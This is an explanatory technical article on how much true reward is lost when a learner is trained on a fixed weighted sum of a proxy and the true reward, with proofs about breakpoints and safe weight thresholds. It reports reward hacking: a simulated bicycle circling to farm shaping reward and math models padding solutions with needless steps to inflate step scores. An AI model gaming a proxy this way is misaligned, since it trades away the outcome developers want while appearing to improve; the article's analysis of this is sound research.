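# Training on a fixed weighted sum of a proxy reward and the true reward: how much true reward is lost

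## What is a fixed blend of proxy and true reward?

In reinforcement learning, a program acts and receives numbers called rewards, and training shifts its behaviour toward whatever brought more reward. The true reward, which measures what the developers want, is often rare or hard to observe, while a proxy reward that only partly agrees with it is easier to obtain in quantity. Developers commonly multiply the proxy reward by a constant, add it to the true reward, and train on the sum. If the constant stays the same throughout training, the sum is a fixed blend. The developers still judge the finished program by the true reward alone, so any true reward it gives up to gain proxy reward is a loss, and the size of that loss depends heavily on the constant.

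Suppose a language model is learning to solve mathematics problems. It writes out a solution token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one), and a checker compares the final answer with the known one. *Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a basic set-up in which the last token of a correct solution gets a reward of 1 and every other token gets 0. A wrong solution gets no reward, so any correct steps in it are ignored. Of 3,000 wrong solutions that Liu, Yu and colleagues sampled during training, 88% had at least one correct step before the first error, and the correct opening made up 34% of the solution on average. When every attempt at a hard problem fails, all the rewards are 0 and the model learns nothing from that problem.

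So developers add a second signal from a process reward model, a separate model that scores each intermediate step. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) explains that such models can score solutions to problems that have no reference answer, and that they locate the point where a solution starts to fail. The scores are plentiful, but *Save the Good Prefix* describes them as often highly biased, and nobody has a well-defined standard for what score a step deserves.

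Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, used a simple version. They trained a small model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. The outcome reward was 1 if the final answer was right and 0 if not. The process reward was the share of the model's steps that matched a calculation in the reference solution. A four-step solution with three matching steps and a wrong answer would get an outcome reward of 0 and a process reward of 0.75.

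Here the outcome reward is the true reward because the developers want correct final answers. Someone whose main goal was sound reasoning could choose a different true reward, since a model can reach a correct answer through bad steps.

### Policies, returns and the blend

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) sets out the standard definitions. The setting is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule that gives the chance of each next state after each action, a distribution over starting states, and a reward for each action in each state. For the language model, a state is the problem plus the text so far, and an action is the next token. A policy gives the probability of each action in every state, and training searches for a good policy.

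The return of one run, or episode, is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards reduced by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. *A Succinct Summary of Reinforcement Learning* (2023) states that a reward k steps ahead counts γ^k times as much as the same reward now. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead counts about 0.37 times as much. A γ below 1 also keeps the sum finite when the episode never ends.

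Write R for the true reward, P for the proxy reward and w for the proxy weight, a constant of zero or more. The fixed blend is

R + wP.

For a policy π, let J_R(π) be its true return, the expected discounted sum of R, and let J_P(π) be its proxy return. Expected discounted sums are linear in the reward, so the policy's return on the blend is J_R(π) + w·J_P(π). Knowing J_R and J_P for each policy is therefore enough to rank all policies at every weight w.

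Many papers write the blend in shares that add up to one, (1−α)R + αP. Dividing by 1−α turns this into R + wP with

w = α/(1−α), or equivalently α = w/(1+w).

Dividing by 1−α leaves the best policy unchanged, because multiplying a whole reward function by a positive constant does not affect which policy is best. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) builds on this fact, among others. The division is harmless only if the objective contains nothing besides these rewards. Because 1−α is below 1, dividing by it makes the rewards larger, so a penalty with its own fixed coefficient would count for relatively less. The share form also has no corresponding finite w at α = 1, which means training on the proxy alone.

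Published weights look more alike than they are until they are converted to the same form. Palandye and colleagues used the share form, as did *SCRIBE* (2026), a method for training language models to use tools. *BoT-GRPO* (2026), another method for training on step scores, gave the step reward a weight of 0.1, 0.5 or 1.0 and the reward for the whole solution a weight of 3.0. These weights do not add up to one, and w is the step reward's weight divided by three.

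| Work | Step-reward weight as published | Proxy weight w |
|---|---|---|
| Palandye and colleagues | 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 (shares) | 0.11, 1, 9 |
| *SCRIBE* | 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 (shares) | 0.11, 0.43, 1, 2.33 |
| *BoT-GRPO* | 0.1, 0.5, 1.0 (against 3.0) | 0.03, 0.17, 0.33 |

So a published "0.5" can mean a weight w of 1 or 0.17. Equal steps in the share also produce very unequal steps in w. For example, raising the share from 0.5 to 0.9 multiplies w by nine.

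### The weight has units

The table still does not make the three works comparable, since w can't be interpreted without knowing the scales of R and P. Suppose a model can adopt one of two styles. Terse solutions are right 60% of the time and score 0.5 on their steps, while elaborate solutions are right 50% of the time and score 0.9. At w = 0.2, the terse style has the higher blended return, 0.70 against 0.68. If the step scorer marks out of 2 instead of 1, which has the same effect as doubling w, the returns become 0.80 for the terse style and 0.86 for the elaborate one, so the elaborate style now has the higher return.

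When a proxy scores each step, its scale often depends on whether the scores are summed or averaged. One earlier method that *Save the Good Prefix* uses as a baseline averages the scores over the steps and combines the average with correctness in share form. If each score lies between 0 and 1, so does the average. If the method summed the scores instead, a twenty-step solution could earn up to 20 points of proxy reward but only one point for being correct, and the proxy's effective weight would grow with the number of steps.

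Discounting can also shift the balance. Suppose γ is 0.99, a step score arrives at token 20, and the verdict arrives at token 200. Discounting leaves the score with 82% of its value and the verdict with 13%, which multiplies the proxy's relative weight by about six. Giving the whole blend at the last token, as that baseline does, avoids this.

A less obvious rescaling happens inside GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a widely used training algorithm that Palandye and colleagues also ran, and it means that a fixed w need not have a constant influence on learning. GRPO samples a group of solutions to the same problem, subtracts the group's average reward from each solution's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. This cancels any constant that multiplies the whole blend, which is convenient for the share form. But if every answer in a group is wrong, R is 0 throughout,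 only wP varies, and the division cancels w as well. The proxy then steers the update at full strength whether w is 0.01 or 10.

In small problems, Karwowski and colleagues fix the units by rescaling each reward so that its worst policy has a return of 0 and its best a return of 1. A weight of 1 then makes the full range of proxy return count as much as the full range of true return. Nobody knows those extremes for a large language model, and developers choose w by trial. Even with sensible units, outcomes may not change in proportion to w. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a power station whose operators want to double its average output, which they may not achieve by doubling the reward for output.

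### Two senses of "sparse"

People call the true reward sparse in two situations. In one, it arrives rarely within an episode: the model writes hundreds of tokens and always gets one score, at the end. In the other, the reward is missing from whole episodes, because the problem has no known answer or nobody paid an expert to check. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) separates the two by whether the learner can observe the reward. The learner always sees an ordinary sparse reward, though it is uninformative most of the time, but receives no value when the reward is unobservable.

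An unobserved reward is not the same as a reward of zero. *Beyond Optimism* models unobserved rewards with a Monitored Markov decision process, in which a second component, the monitor, determines which rewards the learner sees. In one example, the learner can press a button to turn monitoring on, but doing so carries a penalty. The best policy goes to the rewarding cell without pressing the button, since the reward counts whether or not the learner sees it. True return here likewise includes the verdicts that nobody observed. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) also covers the case where some rewards may never be observable, and defines the best policy there by a worst-case standard.

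Some mathematics training also combines true and proxy rewards. *TraPO* (2025) trains on a small set of problems with known answers and a large set without. On the second set, the proxy reward is the model's agreement with itself. With 10% of the labels, it performed nearly as well as full supervision. For unlabeled problems, Shen, Tu and Wang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge*, instead use scores from a second language model that reads the reasoning.

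Missing verdicts change the blend. Suppose a random fraction q of the problems have known answers, the model cannot tell which ones, and training treats a missing verdict as 0 while the proxy scores every problem. The expected return is then q·J_R + w·J_P, which ranks policies exactly as a weight of w/q would if every verdict were present. At q = 0.1, a nominal weight of 0.5 acts like a weight of 5. Multiplying each observed verdict by 1/q restores the intended blend but makes updates noisier. Verdicts that always arrive, but late, need no such correction. They do slow learning, which is the main reason to want a proxy.

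### True-reward loss

Let π_w be a policy with the highest possible return on R + wP. The true-reward loss at weight w is

(the largest J_R(π) over all policies π) − J_R(π_w).

In the two-style example, the best true return is 0.60. At w = 0.2 on the original scale, the terse style is optimal for the blend and the loss is 0, so a small weight can be harmless. At w = 0.4, the elaborate style is optimal and the loss is 0.10, or ten fewer correct answers per hundred. When two policies tie on the blend, the loss may depend on which one training returns.

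The definition concerns the best policy for the blend, but training may stop well short of that policy. A learner trained on the true reward alone, with few verdicts and little time, might end up far below 0.60, and adding a proxy can speed up learning enough to be worth some loss. True-reward loss measures only the damage that would remain no matter how long or how well one trained.

### Occupancy measures and the shape of the policy space

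A policy's return depends on its action probabilities in a complicated way, because an early choice changes which states come later. Karwowski and colleagues avoid this complication by describing a policy by its occupancy measure, which is a standard technique. The occupancy measure lists, for each state-action pair, how often the policy takes that action in that state, with later visits discounted. For example, if a policy is certain to take action a in state s at times 0 and 2, and at no other time, then with γ = 0.9 the entry for that pair is 1 + 0.9² = 1.81.

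The true return is the sum of the occupancy measure's entries, each multiplied by the true reward for its state-action pair. The proxy return is the same sum with the proxy reward in place of the true reward. Both returns are therefore linear in the occupancy measure, and so is the return on any blend of the two rewards. Replacing a policy with its occupancy measure loses nothing important, because the occupancy measure determines the policy in every state the policy visits.

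For a problem with finitely many states and actions, the occupancy measures of all policies form a polytope, a solid with flat faces and finitely many corners. The corners are the occupancy measures of deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state. With two states and two actions, an occupancy measure has four entries, but constraints among them leave only two dimensions, so the polytope is a flat polygon whose corners come from the four deterministic policies. A reward is a direction in this space, and an optimal policy is one whose occupancy measure lies farthest in that direction. At least one optimal policy is deterministic because a linear function on a polytope always reaches its maximum at some corner. Adding wP to R tilts the direction from R toward P. The polytope doesn't change, because it depends on how the world responds to actions and not on the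 reward.

Training a language model with a finite vocabulary and a cap on response length (1,024 tokens for Palandye and colleagues) is formally a finite problem too, though it has far too many corners to list. The neural network can express only some of the policies, so training might never reach the corner that is best in theory.

### The bicycle that rode in circles

In the standard cautionary example, *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal 1,000 metres away. A learner that moves at random will almost never arrive, so a reward for arrival alone teaches it very little. In their first experiments, they also rewarded it for riding toward the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The bicycle circled the starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

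A bicycle riding in circles moves closer to a distant goal for half of each lap, by about the circle's diameter, and moves back during the other half. Only the first half is rewarded, so each lap gives a proxy reward for 40 to 100 metres of progress, although the bicycle ends where it started. Riding straight gives about three times as much proxy reward per metre, but that reward stops on arrival, whereas circling can continue until the episode ends. If γ is close enough to 1 and the reward for arrival is modest, circling gets more of the blended reward. It is less certain that circling was optimal for the rewards in the experiment. Randløv and Alstrøm remarked that circles of a certain radius are physically very stable on a bicycle, so the learner may have settled into the first habit that kept it upright and brought some reward.

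Subtracting the same amount for every metre of retreat would make a lap worth nothing. Ng and colleagues generalised this repair a year later. If the extra reward for a move equals the change in some fixed score of the states, such as closeness to the goal, adding it leaves the best policy unchanged. No other kind of added reward guarantees this without further assumptions about the environment. Another option is to keep the flawed proxy and reduce its weight. According to lecture slides from Brown University (2024), on a variant where the extra reward is for balancing, the accumulated extra can outweigh the reward for arriving, and getting the relative scale of the two rewards right is "tricky in practice".

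Step scores in mathematics have led to behavior similar to the circling. *ScalePRM* (2025) reports training on a blend of 40% step correctness and 60% a verifier's overall verdict, which gives step correctness 0.67 times the weight of the verdict. The models learned to split simple operations into needless sub-steps. Averaging the step scores did not prevent this, because padding dilutes mistakes. One error in four steps scores 0.75, while one error in twenty scores 0.95. The training reward rose steadily, but test accuracy was the lowest of the reward designs compared.

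## How does the optimal policy change as the proxy weight grows?

The circling bicycle and the padded solutions each came from training at one weight. Whether a smaller weight would have avoided them depends on how the best policy for R + wP changes with w. We assume for now that training always finds a policy with the highest possible return on R + wP. Raising w can then only trade true return for proxy return. In a finite problem, this trade happens in jumps, and changing w between jumps has no effect on the best policy.

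### Raising the weight never raises the true return

*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2013) describes a mine where each plan yields different amounts of several minerals, and the value of a plan depends on the day's prices. If one mineral's price rises and the others stay the same, the most valuable plan will yield at least as much of that mineral as before. The proxy weight w plays the same role as that price, while the weight on true return stays fixed at 1. As w grows, the optimal policy's proxy return therefore rises or stays the same.

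The proof takes a few lines. Pick two weights, w₁ < w₂. Let π₁ be optimal at w₁, with true return R₁ and proxy return P₁, and let π₂ be optimal at w₂, with returns R₂ and P₂. Each policy is at least as good as the other at its own weight:

R₁ + w₁P₁ ≥ R₂ + w₁P₂

R₂ + w₂P₂ ≥ R₁ + w₂P₁

Add the two inequalities. The true returns cancel, and what remains rearranges to

(w₂ − w₁)(P₂ − P₁) ≥ 0.

Since w₂ is larger than w₁, P₂ must be at least as large as P₁, so the proxy return never falls as the weight rises. The first inequality also gives R₁ − R₂ ≥ w₁(P₂ − P₁). The right-hand side is zero or more, so the true return never rises.

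The same result is standard in constrained optimisation. Lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University prove that if we minimise an objective plus c times a penalty, then as c grows, the penalty at the solution never rises and the original objective never falls. Setting the objective to minus the true return and the penalty to minus the proxy return gives the result above.

The proof doesn't depend on states, actions or discounting. It applies to any set of policies, including those a particular neural network can express, as long as training finds the best policy in the set. Even an excellent proxy can raise true return only when training is imperfect, because perfect training at w = 0 already gives the highest true return possible. If true return on the training problems rises with w, either the measurements are noisy or training stopped short of the optimum at the lower weights.

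### The best blended return is made of straight lines

For any policy π, the blended return J_R(π) + w·J_P(π) plotted against w is a straight line. Its height at w = 0 is the policy's true return, and its slope is the policy's proxy return. Perfect training at weight w picks a policy whose line is highest at w. The height of that line, V(w), is the best blended return at that weight.

V(w) is the upper edge of a set of straight lines, so it is convex, meaning it can bend upward but never downward. In a finite problem it also has a finite number of straight pieces, because some deterministic policy is optimal at each weight, and with |S| states and |A| actions there are at most |A|^|S| deterministic policies.

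Park, Byeon and colleagues (2024), in *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, prove convexity in the weights differently. They start from the Bellman update, which replaces the value of each state with the best available sum of immediate reward and discounted future value. They show that repeating this update preserves convexity and converges to the optimal value. Their result therefore covers the value of every state as well as the average over starting states. They also prove that each of these values is piecewise linear in the weights.

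Both returns of the optimal policy can be read from the graph of V. The slope at w is the proxy return. Extending the straight piece at w back to w = 0 gives the true return, V(w) − w·V′(w). Because V bends upward, each new piece is steeper than the last and, when extended back, meets the vertical axis at a lower point. So as w grows, the proxy return rises from piece to piece and the true return falls, which is the monotonicity result.

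A breakpoint is a corner in this graph. In *A Survey of Exact and Approximation Algorithms for Linear-Parametric Optimization Problems*, Nemesch, Ruzika and colleagues (2025) define it as a point where two neighbouring intervals of parameter values meet, with one solution staying optimal throughout each interval. *Approximation Algorithms for Right-Hand-Side Parametric Linear Programming Problems* (2026) adds that the curve has a corner only where the solution changes. So developers can change w between breakpoints and the same policy remains optimal. The first breakpoint above zero is the safe threshold, since the blend loses no true return up to that point.

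To find the weight at which two policies tie, set their blended returns equal:

w = (R₁ − R₂) / (P₂ − P₁).

The breakpoint is the true return lost per unit of proxy return gained by moving from π₁ to π₂. When w exceeds this ratio, the optimal policy switches from π₁ to π₂. Policies with the same true return and the same proxy return share a line, so they are tied at every weight, and choosing between them doesn't affect the loss.

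### An example with three policies

Suppose that only three policies matter. Written as (true return, proxy return), policy A is (10, 2), B is (9, 6) and C is (0, 20). C resembles the bicycle that circles forever, collecting a lot of proxy reward without ever reaching its destination. With proxy weight w, the policies' weighted returns are the lines 10 + 2w, 9 + 6w and 20w.

| Proxy weight w | A | B | C | Optimal policy | True-reward loss |
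|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 9 | 0 | A | 0 |
| 0.2 | 10.4 | 10.2 | 4 | A | 0 |
| 0.3 | 10.6 | 10.8 | 6 | B | 1 |
| 0.6 | 11.2 | 12.6 | 12 | B | 1 |
| 0.64 | 11.28 | 12.84 | 12.8 | B | 1 |
| 0.65 | 11.3 | 12.9 | 13 | C | 10 |
| 1 | 12 | 15 | 20 | C | 10 |

As w grows, the optimal policy changes at two breakpoints. It switches from A to B at w = 0.25, where 10 + 2w = 9 + 6w, and from B to C at w = 9/14 (about 0.643), where 9 + 6w = 20w. The lines for A and C cross at w = 10/18 (about 0.556), but the optimal policy doesn't change there because B is higher than both.

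In the share form, the breakpoints are at α = 0.2 and α = 9/23 (about 0.39). The optimal policy is therefore C when the true reward has 60% of the weight and the proxy has 40%, and C collects no true reward.

Exactly at a breakpoint, the weight doesn't determine which policy training returns. At w = 0.25, A and B are both optimal, and so is a policy that randomly picks one of them at the start and follows it, so the loss could be anything from 0 to 1. *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii, 2026) gives this ambiguity as a reason why policies trained on weighted sums can switch abruptly when the weights change.

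Park and colleagues discuss a smaller problem where the ambiguity is as bad as it could be. There is one state, and the three available actions give (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1) on two rewards. Treat the first reward as the true one. At w = 1, always taking the first action and always taking the second give the same blended return, but the first policy gets the highest possible true return and the second gets none. This is the only breakpoint above zero, and as w passes it, the loss jumps from zero to its maximum.

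### An exact formula for the loss

The tie condition at each breakpoint is enough to work out the loss at any weight. Label the breakpoints below w, in increasing order, as w₁, w₂, …, w_k. Let π₀ be the optimal policy before the first one and let π_i be the optimal policy just after w_i, with returns R_i and P_i. At w_i the old and new policies tie, so

R_{i−1} − R_i = w_i(P_i − P_{i−1}).

The left side is the true return lost at that breakpoint. Add these equations for all the breakpoints passed. On the left, every true return except the first and the last cancels, leaving R₀ − R_k, which is the true-reward loss. So

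loss at w = w₁(P₁ − P₀) + w₂(P₂ − P₁) + … + w_k(P_k − P_{k−1}).

Each time the proxy weight passes a breakpoint, the true return falls by the weight at that breakpoint times the jump in proxy return. The loss is the sum of these falls. In the example, the proxy return jumps by 4 at w = 0.25 and by 14 at w = 9/14, so the loss is 0.25 × 4 + (9/14) × 14 = 1 + 9 = 10, which matches the fall in true return from 10 to 0.

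The training weight affects this sum only by determining which breakpoints it includes. In the example, the loss is the same at w = 0.65 as at w = 1,000. True return also falls by more per unit of proxy return gained at each successive breakpoint. The first 4 units of proxy return each reduce true return by 0.25 units, and the next 14 each reduce it by about 0.64.

A jump at w = 0 loses no true return, because the formula multiplies it by zero. Such jumps occur when several policies tie for the best true return. Even a tiny positive weight then makes the one with the highest proxy return optimal. In *The Policy Cliff*, Xu (2025) argues that such ties are very common when language models get a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, because many different solutions reach the same answer.

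One of Xu's examples is a method that trains a model to reason for a requested number of tokens. The reward is 1 for a correct answer, minus 0.0003 for each token by which the solution misses the requested length. Xu interprets the length term as a tie-breaker among equally accurate policies. Even at this small weight, missing by 1,000 tokens lowers the reward by 0.3, so the blend would favour a policy that hits the target over one that misses by 1,000 tokens, even if the first were right 25 percentage points less often. The length term acts purely as a tie-breaker only if there are accurate policies that also hit the target. The trained models did answer more questions correctly than a baseline that imposes a hard token limit, which is encouraging but doesn't rule out some loss compared with the best achievable accuracy.

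The loss formula has a second form that needs only proxy returns. The slope of V is the optimal policy's proxy return, so V(w) equals the best true return plus the area under the graph of proxy return from 0 to w. V(w) is also the current true return plus w times the current proxy return. Combining the two gives

loss at w = w·J_P(π_w) − (area under the proxy return from 0 to w).

At w = 1 in the example, the first term is 20. The area is 2 × 0.25 for A, plus 6 × 0.393 for B, plus 20 × 0.357 for C, which comes to 10. The loss is therefore 20 − 10 = 10, as before. This version also holds when there are infinitely many policies and the optimal one changes gradually instead of jumping.

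### Why a small change of weight can cost a lot

Raising w from 0.64 to 0.65 in the example increases the loss of true reward from 1 to 10, but the best blended return only rises from 12.84 to 13.00. Someone who watched only the training reward would see a slight improvement.

Xu proves a general version of this contrast. If each reward changes by at most δ, each optimal action value (the return from taking an action and behaving optimally afterward) changes by at most δ/(1 − γ). For a proxy whose rewards lie between 0 and 1, changing w by 0.001 at γ = 0.99 therefore changes the optimal values by at most 0.1. The optimal policy has no such limit. If m actions tie for optimal in some state and the policy chooses among them with equal probability, an arbitrarily small change in reward can make one of them the only optimal action. The policy then shifts (m − 1)/m of its probability in that state,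 which is at least half, to that action.

Raising w tilts the reward direction, but the optimal corner of the occupancy polytope stays the same until that direction is perpendicular to an edge. Karwowski and colleagues plotted trained policies for several rewards in a problem with two states and two actions. Past a critical angle between the true reward and the proxy, the policy "snaps to a different endpoint". The two ends of that edge can have very different true returns, even if the tilt was small.

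Most small changes are harmless, however. In an example from *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Function Encoders* (2024), the reward is a constant c times the agent's horizontal position. The agent should go right if c is positive and left if c is negative, so a small change in c matters only near zero. Xu's result also allows the reward to change in any direction, whereas changing w moves it only along P. A small change in w can therefore cause a jump only if w is close to a breakpoint, but developers rarely know where the breakpoints are.

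Large losses can also occur at small weights, because the true return lost at a breakpoint equals the weight there times the gain in proxy return, and that gain can be huge. Suppose that C could pad its work and collect 200 units of proxy return instead of 20. A would then tie with C at w = 10/198, or about 0.05, where B is still worse than both. B would never be optimal, and the loss would jump from 0 to 10 at a weight that caused no loss before.

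Slightly imperfect training adds to the risk near a breakpoint. At w = 0.64, B is optimal, but C's blended return is only 0.3% lower. A training run that gets within 1% of the best blended return could therefore end at B, with a true return of 9, or at C, with a true return of 0. When two very different policies nearly tie, guaranteeing a near-optimal blended return does little to guarantee a good true return.

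Xu also looked for this sensitivity in a large model. He trained a version of Qwen2.5-VL-72B-Instruct, which handles images and text, with separate reward models for safety, human values and general prompts. Two runs used the same data and differed only in a slight change to the safety reward model, but the resulting models performed quite differently on a range of safety and human-value benchmarks. Removing about 200 ambiguous prompts from the data also had a large effect. These results fit the theory, but the comparison is between single trained models, and Xu notes that such runs commonly vary because of training noise. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the differences came from a jump between optimal policies or from noise. It also changed a reward model rather than a weight.

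### What a sweep over a few weights can miss

Developers usually choose a weight by a sweep, training at a handful of weights and comparing the results. In the three-policy example, a sweep over the weights that Palandye and colleagues used (0.11, 1 and 9) would produce A, C and C. It would miss B, which has 90% of A's true return and three times its proxy return. A sweep over 0, 0.3 and 0.6 would produce losses of 0, 1 and 1, which look like a plateau and give no sign of the drop in true return at 0.643.

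Because the proxy return is monotonic in the proxy weight, developers can infer something from a sweep about the weights they didn't test. If two tested weights give the same proxy return, every weight between them must give that proxy return too and, by the loss formula, the same true return. If the proxy returns differ, at least one breakpoint lies between the two weights, so that interval is worth searching.

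The Eisner–Severance method, which Nemesch and colleagues describe, turns this into a systematic search. Here is how it would work for weights from 0 to 1 in the example:

1. Train at both ends, which gives A and C.
2. Calculate the weight at which their lines cross, 0.556, and train there. The result is B, with a blended return of 12.33 against 11.11 for the other two, so the crossing was not a breakpoint.
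3. Repeat the procedure on each side. A and B cross at 0.25, and B and C cross at 0.643. Training at these weights finds nothing better than the policies already in hand, so both are breakpoints.

The search takes five training runs. In general, if it takes B policies to cover the whole range of weights, the method needs between 2B − 1 and 3B − 2 runs. It relies on perfect optimisation and exact values for both returns. With noisy training, a run at a crossing could miss a better policy, and the search would then report a breakpoint that doesn't exist.

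For a small problem with known transition probabilities, you can compute a range of reward values over which a given policy stays optimal without a sweep. *An Inverse Method for Policy-Iteration Based Algorithms* (André and Fribourg, 2009) does this by writing the policy's value in each state as a linear expression in the unknown rewards. For every state and alternative action, it then adds an inequality that holds when switching to that action would not be an improvement. The policy is optimal as long as all the inequalities hold. With 10 states and 4 actions, there are at most 40 inequalities to check, compared with about a million deterministic policies.

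One example is a researcher travelling from Paris to Bologna. A high-speed train reaches Milan in 7 hours, but each departure has a one-in-five chance of a strike, which means a 7-hour wait for the next one. The expected time to Milan is therefore 8.75 hours, and a connecting train takes another hour. A direct night train takes 11 hours. The high-speed route is faster on average until the connecting train takes 2 hours 15 minutes. If the connecting train takes slightly longer than that, the researcher switches to the night train, although the expected journey time hardly changes.

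Even an exact method may have to find an enormous number of breakpoints. Finding the shortest route through a network is a simple decision problem of the kind discussed here, with junctions as states and roads as actions. *Parametric Shortest Paths in Planar Graphs* (2018) studies the case where each road's length is one number plus a parameter times another, so each route's length is again a straight line as a function of the parameter. According to *Two-phase algorithms for the parametric shortest path problem* (2010), there are networks with n junctions where the best route changes n^Ω(log n) times, which grows faster than any polynomial in n. This can happen even when all the numbers are positive and the parameter only increases from zero. For linear programs in general, the number of changes can be exponential in the number of variables.

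Mathematicians constructed these worst cases deliberately, and they don't imply that ordinary pairs of rewards behave this way. Having many breakpoints also isn't necessarily bad for the developer. If the total loss over some range of weights is 10 and is split among a thousand breakpoints, the average drop is 0.01, and true return will appear to decline smoothly unless a few drops are much larger than the rest. With only two breakpoints, as in the example, at least one drop must be 5 or more.

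## How small must the proxy weight be to leave the best policy unchanged?

In a problem with finitely many states and actions, the safe threshold for the proxy weight is always above zero, so even a badly biased proxy does no harm if its weight is small enough. A short formula gives the threshold, but it requires the best true return, which developers rarely know before training.

### A formula for the safe threshold

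Let R* be the best possible true return. Several policies may reach it. Among those, let π* be one with the highest proxy return, and call that proxy return P*. The policy π* is optimal for the blend if, for every other policy π,

R* + wP* ≥ J_R(π) + w·J_P(π).

When π earns no more proxy return than π*, this holds at every weight. When π earns more, its true return must be below R*, because π* already has the highest proxy return of all the truly best policies. The inequality then becomes

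w ≤ (R* − J_R(π)) / (J_P(π) − P*).

The right-hand side is the weight at which π* and π tie, and the safe threshold is the smallest such weight over the deterministic policies that earn more than P*. Randomised policies can't lower the threshold, since their returns are averages of deterministic policies' returns. There are finitely many of these weights, all positive, so the smallest is positive too. If no policy earns more than P*, every weight is safe.

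Below the threshold, the proxy only breaks ties among the policies with the highest true reward. The threshold is set by the policy that loses the least true reward per unit of proxy reward gained, which need not be the policy with the lowest true reward. In the three-policy example, B sets the threshold at 1/4, since the corresponding value for C is higher, at 10/18.

With infinitely many policies, the threshold can be zero. Suppose the available returns lie on a quarter circle, with true return cos θ and proxy return sin θ, so the truly best policy is at θ = 0. A small move away from it loses about θ²/2 of true return and gains about θ of proxy return. The ratio of loss to gain is about θ/2, which approaches zero as θ does, so every positive weight changes the best policy. The resulting loss of true return may still be very small. In this example, it is 0.005 at w = 0.1. Problems with continuous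 actions, such as setting a motor's torque, can have this shape.

### Exact regularization

Mathematicians have studied the same question in linear programming, the optimisation of a linear function over a region with flat faces. Finding the best policy is a linear program if the unknown is the occupancy measure. The objective is the true return, and the constraints require the discounted visits to each state to match the visits that begin there plus the discounted flow from other states. Adding a second term to the objective, here w times the proxy return, is called regularization. The regularization is exact if every solution of the altered program also solves the original.

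Mangasarian and Meyer (1979), in *Nonlinear Perturbation of Linear Programs*, proved that, under mild conditions, adding a small enough second term to a linear program's objective still gives a solution of the original program. Their proof relies on the feasible set's flat faces, which make the original objective worsen by at least some fixed amount α per unit of distance from the set of solutions. If the second term improves by at most K per unit of distance, moving away can't improve the weighted sum at any weight below α/K. On the quarter circle, no positive α exists, because the true return is flat at its peak.

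Friedlander and Tseng (2006), in *Exact Regularization of Convex Programs*, worked out how large the weight can be. They start from a "selection problem", which asks for the solution of the original problem that does best on the added term. For a blend, this means maximising proxy return over all policies whose true return is at least R*. A Lagrange multiplier μ for this problem lets a penalty replace the constraint. If you subtract μ from the proxy return for each unit of true return below R*, π* is still a best choice.

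Friedlander and Tseng proved that regularization is exact if and only if some penalty per unit of true return lost cancels the gain from every policy that earns extra proxy return. They also proved that every proxy weight below 1/μ then leaves the best policy unchanged, where μ is the smallest such penalty. This agrees with the formula above, because μ equals the largest ratio of proxy return gained to true return lost. For example, if the largest ratio is 4 units of proxy return gained per unit of true return lost, then μ = 4 and the threshold is 0.25.

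A multiplier always exists for a linear program, but may not exist when the region has curved sides. In one of their examples, the regularized solution approaches the original as the weight shrinks but never equals it. They also show that the guarantee can fail when the weight is exactly 1/μ. Minimising x + δ|x − 1| over x ≥ 0 gives x = 0 for every weight δ below 1, but at δ = 1 every x between 0 and 1 is equally good.

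Zhan, Huang and colleagues (2022) extended Mangasarian and Meyer's result to decision processes in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability*. Their learner has only a fixed dataset, and the added term penalises policies that stray from it. They proved that when the penalty's weight is below some positive threshold, the best occupancy measure for the penalised problem is also optimal without the penalty. The threshold depends on the decision process, not on the desired accuracy. They assume a well-behaved penalty, which rules out entropy penalties, a common kind that changes the optimum at any positive weight.

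### Why nobody knows the threshold in advance

Finding R* and P* requires solving the problem that the proxy was supposed to help with. Friedlander (2005), in *Exact Regularization of Linear Programs*, knew of no way to avoid this. His procedure solves the original program to get its best value, then solves the selection problem to get the multiplier.

He applied it to 26 test programs, using the sum of the absolute values of the unknowns as the added term. The thresholds ranged from 0.0000014 to 0.99. A weight of 0.0001 would have been small enough in 22 programs and too large in the other four. Some of this spread probably reflects the programs' different units, but developers who combine two reward scales of unknown size have the same difficulty.

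Checking a guess is also hard. A solver can usually certify that its answer is optimal, but a certificate for the regularized program doesn't certify the answer for the original. Friedlander suggests a heuristic from earlier work: solve the program at smaller and smaller weights, and stop when the solution no longer changes. A stable solution is decent evidence but not proof. In the three-policy example, halving w from 0.6 to 0.3 gives the suboptimal policy B both times. The heuristic is also harder to use in reinforcement learning, because at a tiny weight the learner trains almost entirely on the sparse true reward, and a change in the result may only mean that training failed to find the best policy.

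A cautious lower bound needs less information. Suppose every suboptimal deterministic policy falls short of R* by at least Δ, and no policy's proxy return exceeds P* by more than D. Every ratio in the formula is then at least Δ/D, so any weight below Δ/D is safe. This bound can be far stricter than necessary, because the suboptimal policy closest to R* is often not the one with the highest proxy return.

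### More decisions, lower threshold

Because the threshold for a particular problem is so hard to find, Friedlander, Kubal and colleagues (2025) study its typical size in *Average-Case Thresholds for Exact Regularization of Linear Programs*. They keep the constraints fixed, draw the original objective at random from a normal distribution, and bound the probability that a given weight is small enough to leave the best solution unchanged.

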